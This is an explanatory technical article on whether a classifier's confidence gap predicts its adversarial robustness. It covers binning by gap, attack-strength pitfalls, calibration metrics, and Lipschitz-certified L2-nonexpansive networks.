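# Does a classifier's confidence predict its robustness? Accuracy binned by confidence gap

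## What do confidence, margin and robustness mean?

An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every class and predict the class with the highest score. The confidence gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest scores. In *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, Qian and Wegman (2018) argued that for one specially built family of networks, this gap indicates how hard it is to change a prediction by altering the image. To test this, they sorted the test images by gap, divided them into ten bins and measured accuracy in each bin.

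### From pixels to probabilities

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three brightness values per pixel, so a network classifying a photograph of a cat receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Its layers turn these numbers into ten raw scores, called logits. In a simplified example with only three classes, the logits might be 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 0 for frog. The network then predicts cat, with a confidence gap of 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5.

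Logits have no natural unit, so classifiers usually convert them to probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the total. Here the exponentials are 54.6, 12.2 and 1, which add up to 67.8, and the probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The first of these, the probability of the chosen class, is the softmax confidence. (Whether the network is in fact right on 81% of the images to which it gives 0.81 is a question of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy.)

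Softmax confidence and the confidence gap are related but different. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, as Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) point out in *ADS-C*, so adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. The gap determines the ratio between the top two probabilities, about 4.5 to 1 in the example, but not the softmax confidence, which also depends on the other classes. If the frog logit had also been 2.5, the gap would still have been 1.5, but the softmax confidence would have fallen to 0.69.

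On real networks, softmax confidence and the gap differ most at the top of the scale. Ullah and Khojasteh measured an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and found a median softmax confidence above 0.99999. Its gaps were far more spread out, with a 10th percentile of 3.9, a median of 14.4 and a 90th percentile of 21.0. An image with a gap of 14 and one with a gap of 21 both have a softmax confidence of 1.0000 to four decimal places, but sorting by gap still separates them.

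### Distance in input space

The images that a network labels "cat" form a region in the space of all possible images. The edge of that region is the decision boundary, where the cat logit ties with some other logit. An image's input margin is its distance to the nearest point on the boundary, which is the size of the smallest pixel change that alters the predicted class. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) defines it this way whether or not the prediction is right.

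A norm is a rule for combining the changes to thousands of pixel values into a single size. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change. In an image of four pixels, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L2 size of 0.2 and an L-infinity size of 0.1. Changing only one pixel, by 0.2, gives the same L2 size but twice the L-infinity size.

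The difference between a change's L-infinity and L2 sizes grows with the number of pixels. A common L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. An attacker who shifts all 3,072 values by that much makes a change with an L2 size of about 1.74, which is large by the standards of L2 research. A robustness figure therefore means little unless its norm and limit are stated.

Neither norm measures what a person would notice. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats the choice of norm and radius as a modelling assumption, useful because it makes the attacker's power explicit. The size of an everyday change in a norm is also a poor guide to its effect on predictions. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) found that re-saving CIFAR-10 images as JPEG files moved them about half as far in L2 distance as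 a 10% increase in brightness, but changed 21.7% of the networks' predictions, compared with 2.8% for the brightness increase. The input margin concerns the most damaging change of a given size, not typical changes like these.

### Attacks, and accuracy under attack

An adversarial attack is a search for that most damaging change. The attacker starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and looks for another image, within an agreed distance, that it gets wrong. An attacker who knows the network's internal weights can compute whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the network's error. The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, brings the image back within the agreed distance if necessary, and repeats. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that for a great many trained networks the successful changes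 are too small to see on a display, and that they take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack of limited size. The two can differ greatly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, includes one undefended CIFAR-10 network for comparison. That network's clean accuracy is 94.78%, and its robust accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 is 0.0%.

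Measured robust accuracy depends on how well the attack searches. When an attack fails on an image, the network may be robust there, or the attack may not have found a change that would work. Qian and Wegman ran an attack with an L2 limit of 3 against a defended network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy was 91.7% after 100 iterations of the search, 51.5% after 1,000, and 7.6% after a million. The network was trained against L-infinity attacks, so it was not at its best here, but that doesn't explain why accuracy kept falling as the search went on. Measured input margins have the same problem. Computing a margin exactly is intractable for deep networks, so researchers usually run an attack that looks for the smallest successful change. The size of that change is only an upper bound on the margin, since a smaller one may exist.

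### Three kinds of classifier

An ordinary network is trained for accuracy alone. In adversarial training, an attack alters the training images at each step, and the network adjusts its weights to classify the altered versions correctly. This works fairly well in tests, but the attacks used in training are imperfect searches, so the procedure proves nothing about the finished network. It also lowers accuracy on clean (unaltered) images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports average clean accuracy of 87.49% and robust accuracy of 53.44% for 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points below that of undefended networks with the same or a closely related architecture.

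For each image, a certified model lets us compute a certified radius and prove that no smaller change to the image alters the prediction. One way to make this possible is to build the network so that its Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, stays below a known limit. Qian and Wegman's networks are built this way. The certified radius is a lower bound on the input margin and an attack gives an upper estimate, so the true margin lies between them.

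Certified models are measured by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least a given size. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports that its model BRONet-L reaches 70.6% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 36/255, and 42.5% at three times that radius. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports better results than earlier certified models on nearly every measure, but the 2025 paper also tests BRONet-L against L-infinity attacks, which allows a rough comparison of all three kinds of model.

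| Kind of model | CIFAR-10 example | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under L-infinity attacks of 8/255 | Proof of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Undefended network on RobustBench | 94.78% | 0.0% | No |
| Adversarially trained | Top entry on RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% | No |
| Certified | BRONet-L | 81.6% | 21.0% | Yes, for small L2 changes |

The comparison puts the certified model at a disadvantage because an L-infinity limit of 8/255 permits changes about twelve times as large, in L2 terms, as the smallest radius in BRONet-L's reported certified results. Still, the best adversarially trained networks resist known attacks better than this certified model does, although nobody can prove that they are robust. Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being certifiable are logically independent. For a simple linear classifier, a formula gives the exact distance from any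 image to the boundary, so the classifier is certifiable even if those distances are tiny and it is not robust.

### Correct, or merely stable?

A "reliable" prediction may be one that is correct, or one that would stay the same after a small change to the input. A prediction can have either property without the other. In an extreme example, the undefended network in the table classifies nearly 95% of the images correctly, but the attack makes essentially all of those correct predictions wrong.

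Stable but wrong predictions get less attention. Kalita and Singh tested a network on small retinal scans in four diagnostic classes, and it classified 62.9% of them correctly. When they applied six mild alterations, such as slight blur or noise, the predicted label stayed the same 91.3% of the time. One of the six, a two-degree rotation, left these tiny images unchanged, so the figure for the other five is about 90%. Many of the wrong predictions were therefore stable. The errors came partly from the training data, in which only 8% of scans showed drusen, a kind of deposit under the retina, compared with a quarter of the test set. The network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its mistakes on them were as stable as its other predictions. Mild blur is not an adversarial attack, so these figures don't directly measure input margins. But proving the predictions stable would not have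 helped with the mistakes, because a certificate for a wrong prediction guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

Robust accuracy combines accuracy and robustness, since an image counts only if the network classifies it correctly and still does so when the image is perturbed. A network with 50% robust accuracy could classify every unperturbed image correctly but get half of them wrong after perturbation, or it could classify only half correctly and never change its predictions.

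### Why the gap might track the margin, and why it might not

The confidence gap might indicate how stable a prediction is, because it is zero on the decision boundary, where the top two logits tie, and so is the input margin, which is the distance to that boundary. It seems natural that an image with a large gap should lie far from the boundary.

Ngnawé and colleagues make this intuition more exact. The last layer of a typical network is linear, meaning it computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, the numbers that the earlier layers have extracted from the image. In the space of those features, the boundary between two classes is flat, and the distance to it equals the difference between the two logits divided by a constant that depends on the weights. If that constant is the same for every pair of classes, the confidence gap is exactly proportional to the distance to the nearest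 boundary. But this distance may not match the distance in pixel space, because the earlier layers have stretched some directions of pixel space and squeezed others.

Kalita and Singh prove that a change to an image can alter the predicted class only if it shifts the logits by an L2 distance of at least the gap divided by √2. For the cat photograph, which has a gap of 1.5, this minimum is about 1.06, reached by lowering the cat logit by 0.75 and raising the dog logit by 0.75. The logits of one image do not show how large a change in the pixels would produce that shift.

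Part of the difficulty is that the gap depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling every logit of the cat photograph raises the gap to 3.0 and the softmax confidence to 0.95. Doing this for every image moves no decision boundary, so the predictions and input margins stay the same. Comparing gaps between networks can therefore mislead. Qian and Wegman trained an ordinary MNIST network with an average gap of 68.3 and 0% accuracy under attack, while their own network had an average gap of only 2.8 and kept 20.3% accuracy under the same attack. They call the larger gap "meaningless". Within a single network, though, doubling all the logits doesn't change how the images rank by gap, so it wouldn't affect a test that only sorts them that way.

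Uneven slopes are a bigger problem, because sorting images by gap sorts them by input margin only if the slope does not vary too much from one image to the next. Suppose the cat photograph's gap of 1.5 shrinks at a rate of 30 per unit of L2 distance along the shortest path to the boundary. Its input margin is then 1.5/30 = 0.05. A second image has a gap of only 0.6, but that gap shrinks at a rate of 2 per unit, which gives a margin of 0.3. Changing the second image's classification takes a perturbation six times as large, even though its gap is smaller. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* that a larger gap between logits need not mean a larger distance in input space.

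## How is accuracy measured by confidence bin, and how should the bins be read?

Slopes differ from image to image in any real network, but perhaps not by enough to spoil the ranking by gap. Qian and Wegman checked this by experiment. Their test needs a trained network, a set of test images and an attack:

1. Run the network on every unaltered test image and record the confidence gap.
2. Sort the images from the largest gap to the smallest.
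3. Cut the sorted list into ten bins of equal size.
4. Attack every image, with the same norm, size limit and search effort throughout.
5. For each bin, report the share of images that the network still classifies correctly.

CIFAR-10 and MNIST each have 10,000 test images, so each of the ten bins holds 1,000 images. If the gap indicates robustness, accuracy should fall from bin 1 to bin 10. On MNIST, Qian and Wegman's own network kept 95% accuracy in bin 1 and 67% in bin 2.

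Other researchers have varied the design. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) plots accuracy under attack against the size of the gap, without equal bins. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Qin, Wang and colleagues sorted images by robustness and measured confidence in each group.

The gap in step 1 is computed on the clean image. In deployment, a network may receive an image that an attacker has already altered, and the altered image can have a larger gap than the original. The bins therefore show which clean images an attacker could have made the network misclassify, but not how far to trust its prediction on an image of unknown origin.

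### Two models with the same robust accuracy

The table shows the accuracy under attack of two invented models, A and B, in each bin. Both have a robust accuracy of 40% on 10,000 images. Bin 1 holds the images with the largest confidence gaps.

| Bin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 85% | 70% | 55% | 40% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
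| Model B | 42% | 41% | 40% | 41% | 39% | 40% | 40% | 39% | 40% | 38% |

A user of Model A can accept the predictions in bins 1 and 2, where 90% withstand the attack, and pass the other images to a person or a slower system. The cutoff is the confidence gap at the border between bins 2 and 3. Applying it to a new clean image takes one run of the network and no attack, but the cutoff is only reliable if new images resemble the test images. Accepting five bins instead of two would lower the share that withstands the attack to 69%. With Model B, only 41.5% of the predictions in the best two bins withstand the attack, which is hardly better than accepting everything.

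Model A's ranking is good but imperfect. A perfect ranking would put all 4,000 robust images ahead of the others, giving four bins at 100% and six at 0%. In Model A, the attack succeeds on 50 of the 1,000 images with the largest gaps.

A steep change in accuracy across the bins also doesn't mean that a model is robust. A third model with 60% accuracy in every bin would resist the attack more often than Model A, even though its confidence gap wouldn't help predict which images it classifies correctly under attack. Each model sorts the images by its own gaps, so bin 1 of Model A and bin 1 of Model B contain different images.

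### Noise, and bins that have to be flat

Each bin's accuracy is estimated from 1,000 images, so a different 1,000 would give a slightly different figure. The typical size of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n) for a bin of n images with accuracy p. It is about 0.7 percentage points at 95% accuracy and 1.5 points at 67%, so a drop from 95% to 67% between neighbouring bins is far too large to be chance.

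Small differences between bins can arise by chance. Even if all ten bins had a true accuracy of 40%, the highest and lowest measured accuracies would typically differ by nearly 5 points. Model B's bins differ by only 4 points, so their slight downward drift could easily be noise.

Attacks take a lot of computation, so researchers often run them on far fewer images. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 42 pretrained image models on 994 images. Ten equal bins would hold about 99 images each, and the standard error for a bin with 40% accuracy would be nearly 5 percentage points. The drop from 25% to 15% in the middle of Model A's range would then be hard to tell from chance.

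Bins can also be flat because the attack is too strong or too weak to separate the images. The undefended network on RobustBench fails on essentially every image at the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255, so all ten of its bins would be at zero, even if its confidence gap ranked the input margins perfectly. At an overall robust accuracy of 3%, bin 1 can't exceed 30%, even if it contains every surviving image. If the attack is so weak that nearly every image survives, all the bins are close to 100%.

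The solution is to choose a limit at which some images survive the attack and others don't. Huang and colleagues used an L-infinity limit of 0.375/255, about a twentieth of the usual one, because enough images survived it in their models to allow a comparison. Even so, they excluded two models from some analyses because fewer than 5% of the images survived a longer attack.

### Images that were wrong before the attack

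Images that the network misclassified from the start also count as failures. They tend to have small gaps, so they collect in the lower bins and pull accuracy down there.

Suppose a network correctly classifies 98% of the clean images in bin 1 but only 50% of those in bin 10, and the attack overturns half of the correct predictions in each bin. Accuracy under attack is then 49% in bin 1 and 25% in bin 10. This difference comes entirely from mistakes on clean images, because the attack was equally successful in both bins, but it makes the confidence gap seem to predict robustness.

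A second row of figures solves this problem by showing the percentage of initially correct predictions that the attack flips. Here it would be 50% in both bins. Huang and colleagues likewise record only images that the model gets right before the attack. The drawback is a smaller sample where it matters most. Bin 10 would have 500 usable images instead of 1,000, and its standard error would rise to 2.2 points.

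Wrong predictions can flip too, sometimes to the right answer. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that such a flip is a correction from the user's point of view, and argues that robust error is the right quantity for bounding how well a classifier generalises. But flips of wrong predictions also matter for measuring how hard a prediction is to overturn, and they are best reported in a separate row.

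### Weak attacks

An attack that searches poorly inflates the measured accuracy of the bins. Huang and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard step-by-step attack on a network whose weights are known. One of their models, ViT-B/16, kept 60.1% of its correct predictions when the attack ran for 10 steps, but only 8.4% when it ran for 200. Another, DINO ViT-S/16, lost 2.0 points over the same increase. Across the 42 models, the survival rate at 10 steps was almost uncorrelated with the later loss (rank correlation −0.006). The short attack is appealing because it takes about 2 GPU-hours, compared with 41 for the long one.

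An attack with enough steps can still be weak if its gradient vanishes. Most gradient attacks try to increase the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability p given to the correct class. Croce and Hein (2020) explain in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the gradient of this loss is a sum over classes, in which the correct class has weight 1 − p and every other class has its own probability as its weight. When p is almost exactly 1, all the weights are almost zero, and the computer may round the gradient to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. In one CIFAR-10 model that they tested, the gradient vanished for almost every pixel value. Dividing all the logits by a constant made the attack work far better.

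This failure could badly distort the binning test. Images with large gaps have softmax confidence closest to 1, so the attack would fail most often in the top bins. Accuracy would then decline from bin 1 to bin 10 even if the gap were unrelated to the input margin.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, deliberately produced false robustness in a language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They divided the model's logits by a very small number, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. This raised the average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98% without changing any predictions. They then ran four attacks that replace words or alter characters.

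| Attack | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy of the overconfident version | Same version, after the attacker corrects the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.4% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 65.6% | 21.6% |

The overconfident version looked up to three times as robust as the original model, although its decisions were identical. TextFooler and PWWS begin by ranking the words of a review by their influence on the output, and that ranking became unreliable when every confidence was near 100%. Its average correlation with the original model's ranking was below 0.3 for both attacks.

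To remove the illusion, Raina and colleagues attacked a rescaled copy of the model, using the temperature at which the copy's probabilities best fitted a set of labelled reviews. They then gave the altered reviews to the unmodified model. Rescaling changes no predictions, so a review that fools the copy also fools the model.

Extreme underconfidence had a similar but smaller effect. With average confidence at almost exactly 50%, accuracy under DeepWordBug was 32.2%, and correcting the temperature as before lowered it only to 31.5%. Searching directly for the temperature that made the attack most successful lowered it to 22.0%.

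The illusion of robustness can also arise by accident. Raina and colleagues tested a recent adversarial training method whose models were nearly 100% confident in almost every prediction, and traced the overconfidence to a step that normalises gradients during training. Accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack fell from 66.7% to 22.9% after the temperature correction. Adversarial training without the normalisation step produced smaller gains, which barely changed after the correction. Since gains can survive the correction, a large drop is good evidence that the apparent robustness was not real.

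Image classifiers have the same problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj et al., 2021) examined a defence that gives more weight in training to images near the decision boundary. The defence's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.76% under a 20-step attack, compared with 46.73% for standard adversarial training. Multiplying the logits by ten during the attack lowered the defence's accuracy to 43.89%, whereas running the ordinary attack for 200 steps barely lowered it. The same multiplication made the attack less effective against standard adversarial training, so no single scale suits every model. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in networks trained on voting data, and these networks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1.

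Croce and Hein's solution is a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. For a correctly classified image, it is minus the confidence gap divided by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits. The cat photograph, with logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 0, gets −1.5/4.0 = −0.375, and doubling every logit gives −3.0/8.0, which is the same. One of the four attacks in their AutoAttack uses this loss. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers, and for 13 of them the robust accuracy was more than 10 points lower than reported.

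A careful binning test would use an attack of this kind, or repeat the attack at several logit scales and count an image as robust only if it survives every attack. It would also add attack steps until the measured accuracy stops falling.

### How the test differs from calibration

The binning test resembles an older one, the reliability diagram, which checks calibration at every level of confidence. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) draw the diagram by dividing the range of softmax confidence from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width, grouping the predictions by interval, and plotting each group's accuracy. A well-calibrated classifier gives points close to the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence.

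The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the group of predictions in interval m, |Bₘ| is its size, and n is the total number of predictions. The terms acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose 8,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and another 2,000 have an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.50. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. The maximum calibration error, the largest difference in any group, is 0.10.

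It is no longer safe to assume that newer networks are more overconfident than older ones. Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were much more overconfident than those of a decade earlier, but *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which newer designs, including vision transformers, were both accurate and well calibrated.

A reliability diagram normally uses clean images, while the binning test measures accuracy under attack. The diagram also has a target, the diagonal, but a confidence gap of 3 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy, so only the order of the bins matters in the binning test. In an ordinary network like the one Ullah and Khojasteh measured, most images would fall into the diagram's top interval, and as Guo and colleagues note, the diagram doesn't show how many predictions each interval holds. Bins of equal size avoid that problem.

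A classifier can be well calibrated without ranking its predictions well, and the reverse is also possible. A classifier that gives every image a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) compares 523 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. In one family of networks, the larger models were worse calibrated but better at ranking their correct predictions above their mistakes. In another family, the larger models were better calibrated but worse at ranking.

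Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant changes calibration but leaves the ten bins as they were, provided the constant is the same for every image. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defence that multiplies the logits by a new random number at each query, to confuse attackers who can see only the output scores. This doesn't move the decision boundaries, but it would shuffle the ranking by gap.

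With three or more classes, rescaling the logits can change how inputs rank by softmax confidence, but not how they rank by gap. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with two inputs. The first has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and a softmax confidence of 0.576. The second has logits of 0, −0.1 and −3, and a softmax confidence of 0.512. Dividing all the logits by 3 changes the confidences to 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses their order. The gaps between the top two logits shrink from 1 and 0.1 to 0.33 and 0.03, but keep their order. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) warns that researchers could make a softmax-based score look better or worse by rescaling the logits. At very large scales, softmax confidence ranks inputs as the gap does, because the runner-up class accounts for nearly all the remaining probability.

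### Summarising the ranking in one number

Ten percentages are awkward to compare across dozens of models, so researchers often report a single number, most commonly the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen robust image has a larger gap than a randomly chosen image that is misclassified under attack. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) writes the AUROC this way, as an average over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect item. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. If pairs within the same bin count as ties, Model A scores 0.89 and Model B scores 0.51.

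Kalita and Singh tested whether low softmax confidence could identify images that an attacker had altered by up to 2/255, and found an AUROC of 0.37. A value below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed, and here the attacked images tended to have higher confidence than the clean ones. So a cutoff based on clean images can't simply be applied to images that may have been attacked.

AUROC needs a yes-or-no outcome, so it depends on the attack limit. The Kendall rank correlation avoids this by comparing the gap directly with the input margin. For every pair of images, we check whether the one with the larger gap also has the larger margin. The correlation is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. If three images have gaps of 3, 2 and 1 and margins of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, two pairs agree and one disagrees, which gives (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.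 A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, a property that Ngnawé and colleagues call margin consistency. They report a correlation and an AUROC for each model. The correlation requires an estimated margin for every image, and a weak attack can distort those estimates just as it distorts the bins.

The risk-coverage curve is closer to the user's decision about which inputs to accept. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines coverage as the share of inputs that the user accepts, and selective risk as the error rate among them. If we count errors under attack, Model A has a risk of 5% at 10% coverage, 10% at 20% coverage and 60% at full coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes that a random ranking has the same risk at every coverage. Model B's ranking is close to random, so its curve is nearly level at about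 60%. The same paper also reports the coverage available at a chosen risk. At 10% risk, Model A offers 20% coverage and Model B essentially none.

The area under this curve is a common summary, but *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises it for giving too much weight to a few failures at the highest confidence. Its alternative, the AUGRC, replaces selective risk with the share of all inputs that the user accepts and the classifier gets wrong. Lower values are better, and a formula links it to AUROC and accuracy:

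AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

With robust accuracy as acc, Model A has an AUGRC of 0.21 and Model B has 0.30. But a model with 60% robust accuracy and a random ranking would score 0.20, slightly better than Model A. The AUGRC is a reasonable way to choose a model to deploy, but we need the AUROC or the bins to tell whether the gap predicts robustness.

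## Why would a Lipschitz bound make the confidence gap meaningful?

The logits of the cat photograph must shift by at least 1.06 before its predicted class can change, but we can't tell from the logits alone how much the pixels must change to cause that shift. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the logits can change as the image changes, so we can use it to convert the gap between logits into a minimum distance in pixel space.

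### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. Here both distances are L2 distances. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) describes the constant loosely as a bound on the slope of f: if the input changes by ε, the output changes by at most Lε. A function whose constant is at most 1 is called 1-Lipschitz or nonexpansive, because it never moves two points further apart.

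A network is a chain of layers, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. For example, three layers with constants 2, 3 and 5 give a network constant of at most 30. The true value is often far lower, since the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer squeezes. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, note that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, and that for ordinary networks the product is usually too large to give a useful guarantee. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention layers, the core of transformer models, have no finite constant over all possible inputs.

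### From a gap to a guaranteed distance

Suppose a network predicts class i for an image x, with confidence gap g. Let x′ be any image for which it predicts a different class j, and let d be the L2 distance between the two images. We write yᵢ(x) for the logit of class i at x. The aim is to show that d can't be small, and the proof begins with three facts that hold for any classifier:

1. At x, class i leads every other class by at least g, so yᵢ(x) − yⱼ(x) ≥ g.
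2. At x′, class j has the highest logit, so yᵢ(x′) − yⱼ(x′) ≤ 0.
3. Let a = yᵢ(x) − yᵢ(x′) be the fall in the old winner's logit, and b = yⱼ(x′) − yⱼ(x) the rise in the new winner's. Subtracting line 2 from line 1 gives a + b ≥ g.

If each logit is 1-Lipschitz on its own, two more lines finish the proof:

4. Neither logit can change by more than the image does, so a ≤ d and b ≤ d.
5. Hence g ≤ a + b ≤ 2d, and d ≥ g/2.

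If the whole vector of logits is 1-Lipschitz, the ending is different:

4. The L2 distance between the two logit vectors includes at least the changes a and b, so a² + b² ≤ d².
5. (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), because the right side minus the left side is (a − b)², which is never negative.
6. Hence g² ≤ (a + b)² ≤ 2d², and d ≥ g/√2.

Qian and Wegman prove both results. If the cat photograph's gap of 1.5 came from a network of the first type, no change with an L2 size below 0.75 could alter the prediction. For the second type, the limit would be 1.06. If the Lipschitz constant is L instead of 1, we divide the radius by L. Brau and colleagues give a version for other norms, where √2 becomes 2 if we measure both images and logits in the L-infinity norm.

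Qian and Wegman chose the first guarantee for their classifiers because it makes large gaps easier to reach, even though the second looks better. Ten logits that are each 1-Lipschitz can form a vector with a Lipschitz constant as high as √10, or about 3.16. Requiring the whole vector to be 1-Lipschitz would allow the ten logits much less combined change.

The inequality d ≥ g/2 holds for every image x′ of another class, so it also limits the gap to at most twice the input margin. An image close to the boundary therefore can't have a large gap. If two images with different predicted classes are a distance D apart, their gaps add up to at most 2D. Qian and Wegman saw this effect when they assigned the MNIST training labels entirely at random. Similar digits then often had different labels, and a network that fitted them could only have small gaps. The average gap on the training images was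 0.09, compared with 2.84 for the correct labels.

### How an L2NNN is built

Qian and Wegman make every layer of their L2-nonexpansive neural network (L2NNN) nonexpansive, so the whole network is nonexpansive. Shrinking every signal would be an easy way to do this, but it would also shrink the confidence gaps and leave guarantees close to zero. Much of the design therefore aims to preserve the distance between images of different classes.

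A linear layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, is nonexpansive exactly when the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW is at most 1. That condition is hard to enforce during training, so Qian and Wegman use an upper bound on the eigenvalue, b(W). To compute it, they take the absolute values of the entries of WᵀW, add up each row and keep the largest sum. They do the same for WWᵀ and set b(W) to the smaller result. The layer then uses W/√b(W) in place of W.

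For example, let W have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). WᵀW has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so its largest row sum is 3, and the largest row sum of WWᵀ is also 3. The layer therefore divides W by √3 (about 1.73). The true Lipschitz constant of W is 1.62, so the scaled layer has a constant of 0.93. This error is safe because the constant stays below 1. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, a common way to estimate a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early therefore underestimates the constant and overstates the certified radius.

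Convolutional layers need a further correction. They apply a small filter at overlapping positions, which in effect copies each pixel several times. A 3-by-3 filter that moves one pixel at a time uses each pixel up to nine times. This could stretch distances by a factor of √9 = 3, so the layer first divides its input by 3. Some networks send a signal along two branches that later rejoin. An L2NNN multiplies one copy by a learned number t between 0 and 1 and the other by √(1 − t²), so the two copies together are no longer than the original.

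ReLU and max-pooling are already nonexpansive, but they lose distance unnecessarily. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns both −1 and −3 into 0 and loses the distance of 2 between them. A two-sided ReLU outputs both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which turns these inputs into (0, 1) and (0, 3), still 2 apart. Max-pooling replaces a small window of values with the largest one. If a window contains four values of 0.5 in one image and four zeros in another, the two windows are an L2 distance of 1 apart, but max-pooling reduces this to 0.5. Norm-pooling takes the L2 norm of the window instead and keeps the full distance of 1.

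The first two of the training loss's three terms are cross-entropy losses on enlarged logits. The logits need enlarging because a nonexpansive network's logits lie close together. At the CIFAR-10 network's average gap of 0.34, a softmax on the raw logits would make the top class only 1.4 times as probable as the runner-up. The first term multiplies each logit by its own learned factor, to help the network learn any feature an ordinary network could use. The second multiplies all the logits by one common factor, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. The finished classifier uses none of these factors.

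The third term rewards large gaps:

average of log(1 − p) / z

Here p is the softmax probability of the correct class after multiplying all the logits by a constant z. Suppose the network is right, with a gap of g, and z is large. Then 1 − p is roughly e^(−zg), its logarithm is roughly −zg, and dividing by z leaves −g. Each extra unit of gap therefore lowers the loss by about one unit, however large the gap already is. Cross-entropy alone is roughly e^(−g) for a confident correct prediction, so widening the gap further would barely reduce it. If the network is wrong, p is close to 0 and the image contributes almost nothing to the third term.

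*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) pursues the same goal with a fixed target. A network with Lipschitz constant L can certify a radius c only if the correct logit exceeds every other logit by at least √2cL. The method adds that amount to every other logit during training, so an image counts as correctly classified only if the original logits have the required margin.

Qian and Wegman tested what each component contributes by training MNIST networks with one component missing. They attacked these networks using 1,000 iterations and an L2 limit of 3.

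| Network | Clean accuracy | Average gap | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full L2NNN | 98.7% | 2.8 | 20.3% |
| Without the loss term for large gaps | 99.2% | 2.2 | 8.9% |
| Max-pooling instead of norm-pooling | 98.8% | 1.3 | 9.9% |
| Ordinary ReLU | 98.0% | 2.5 | 15.1% |
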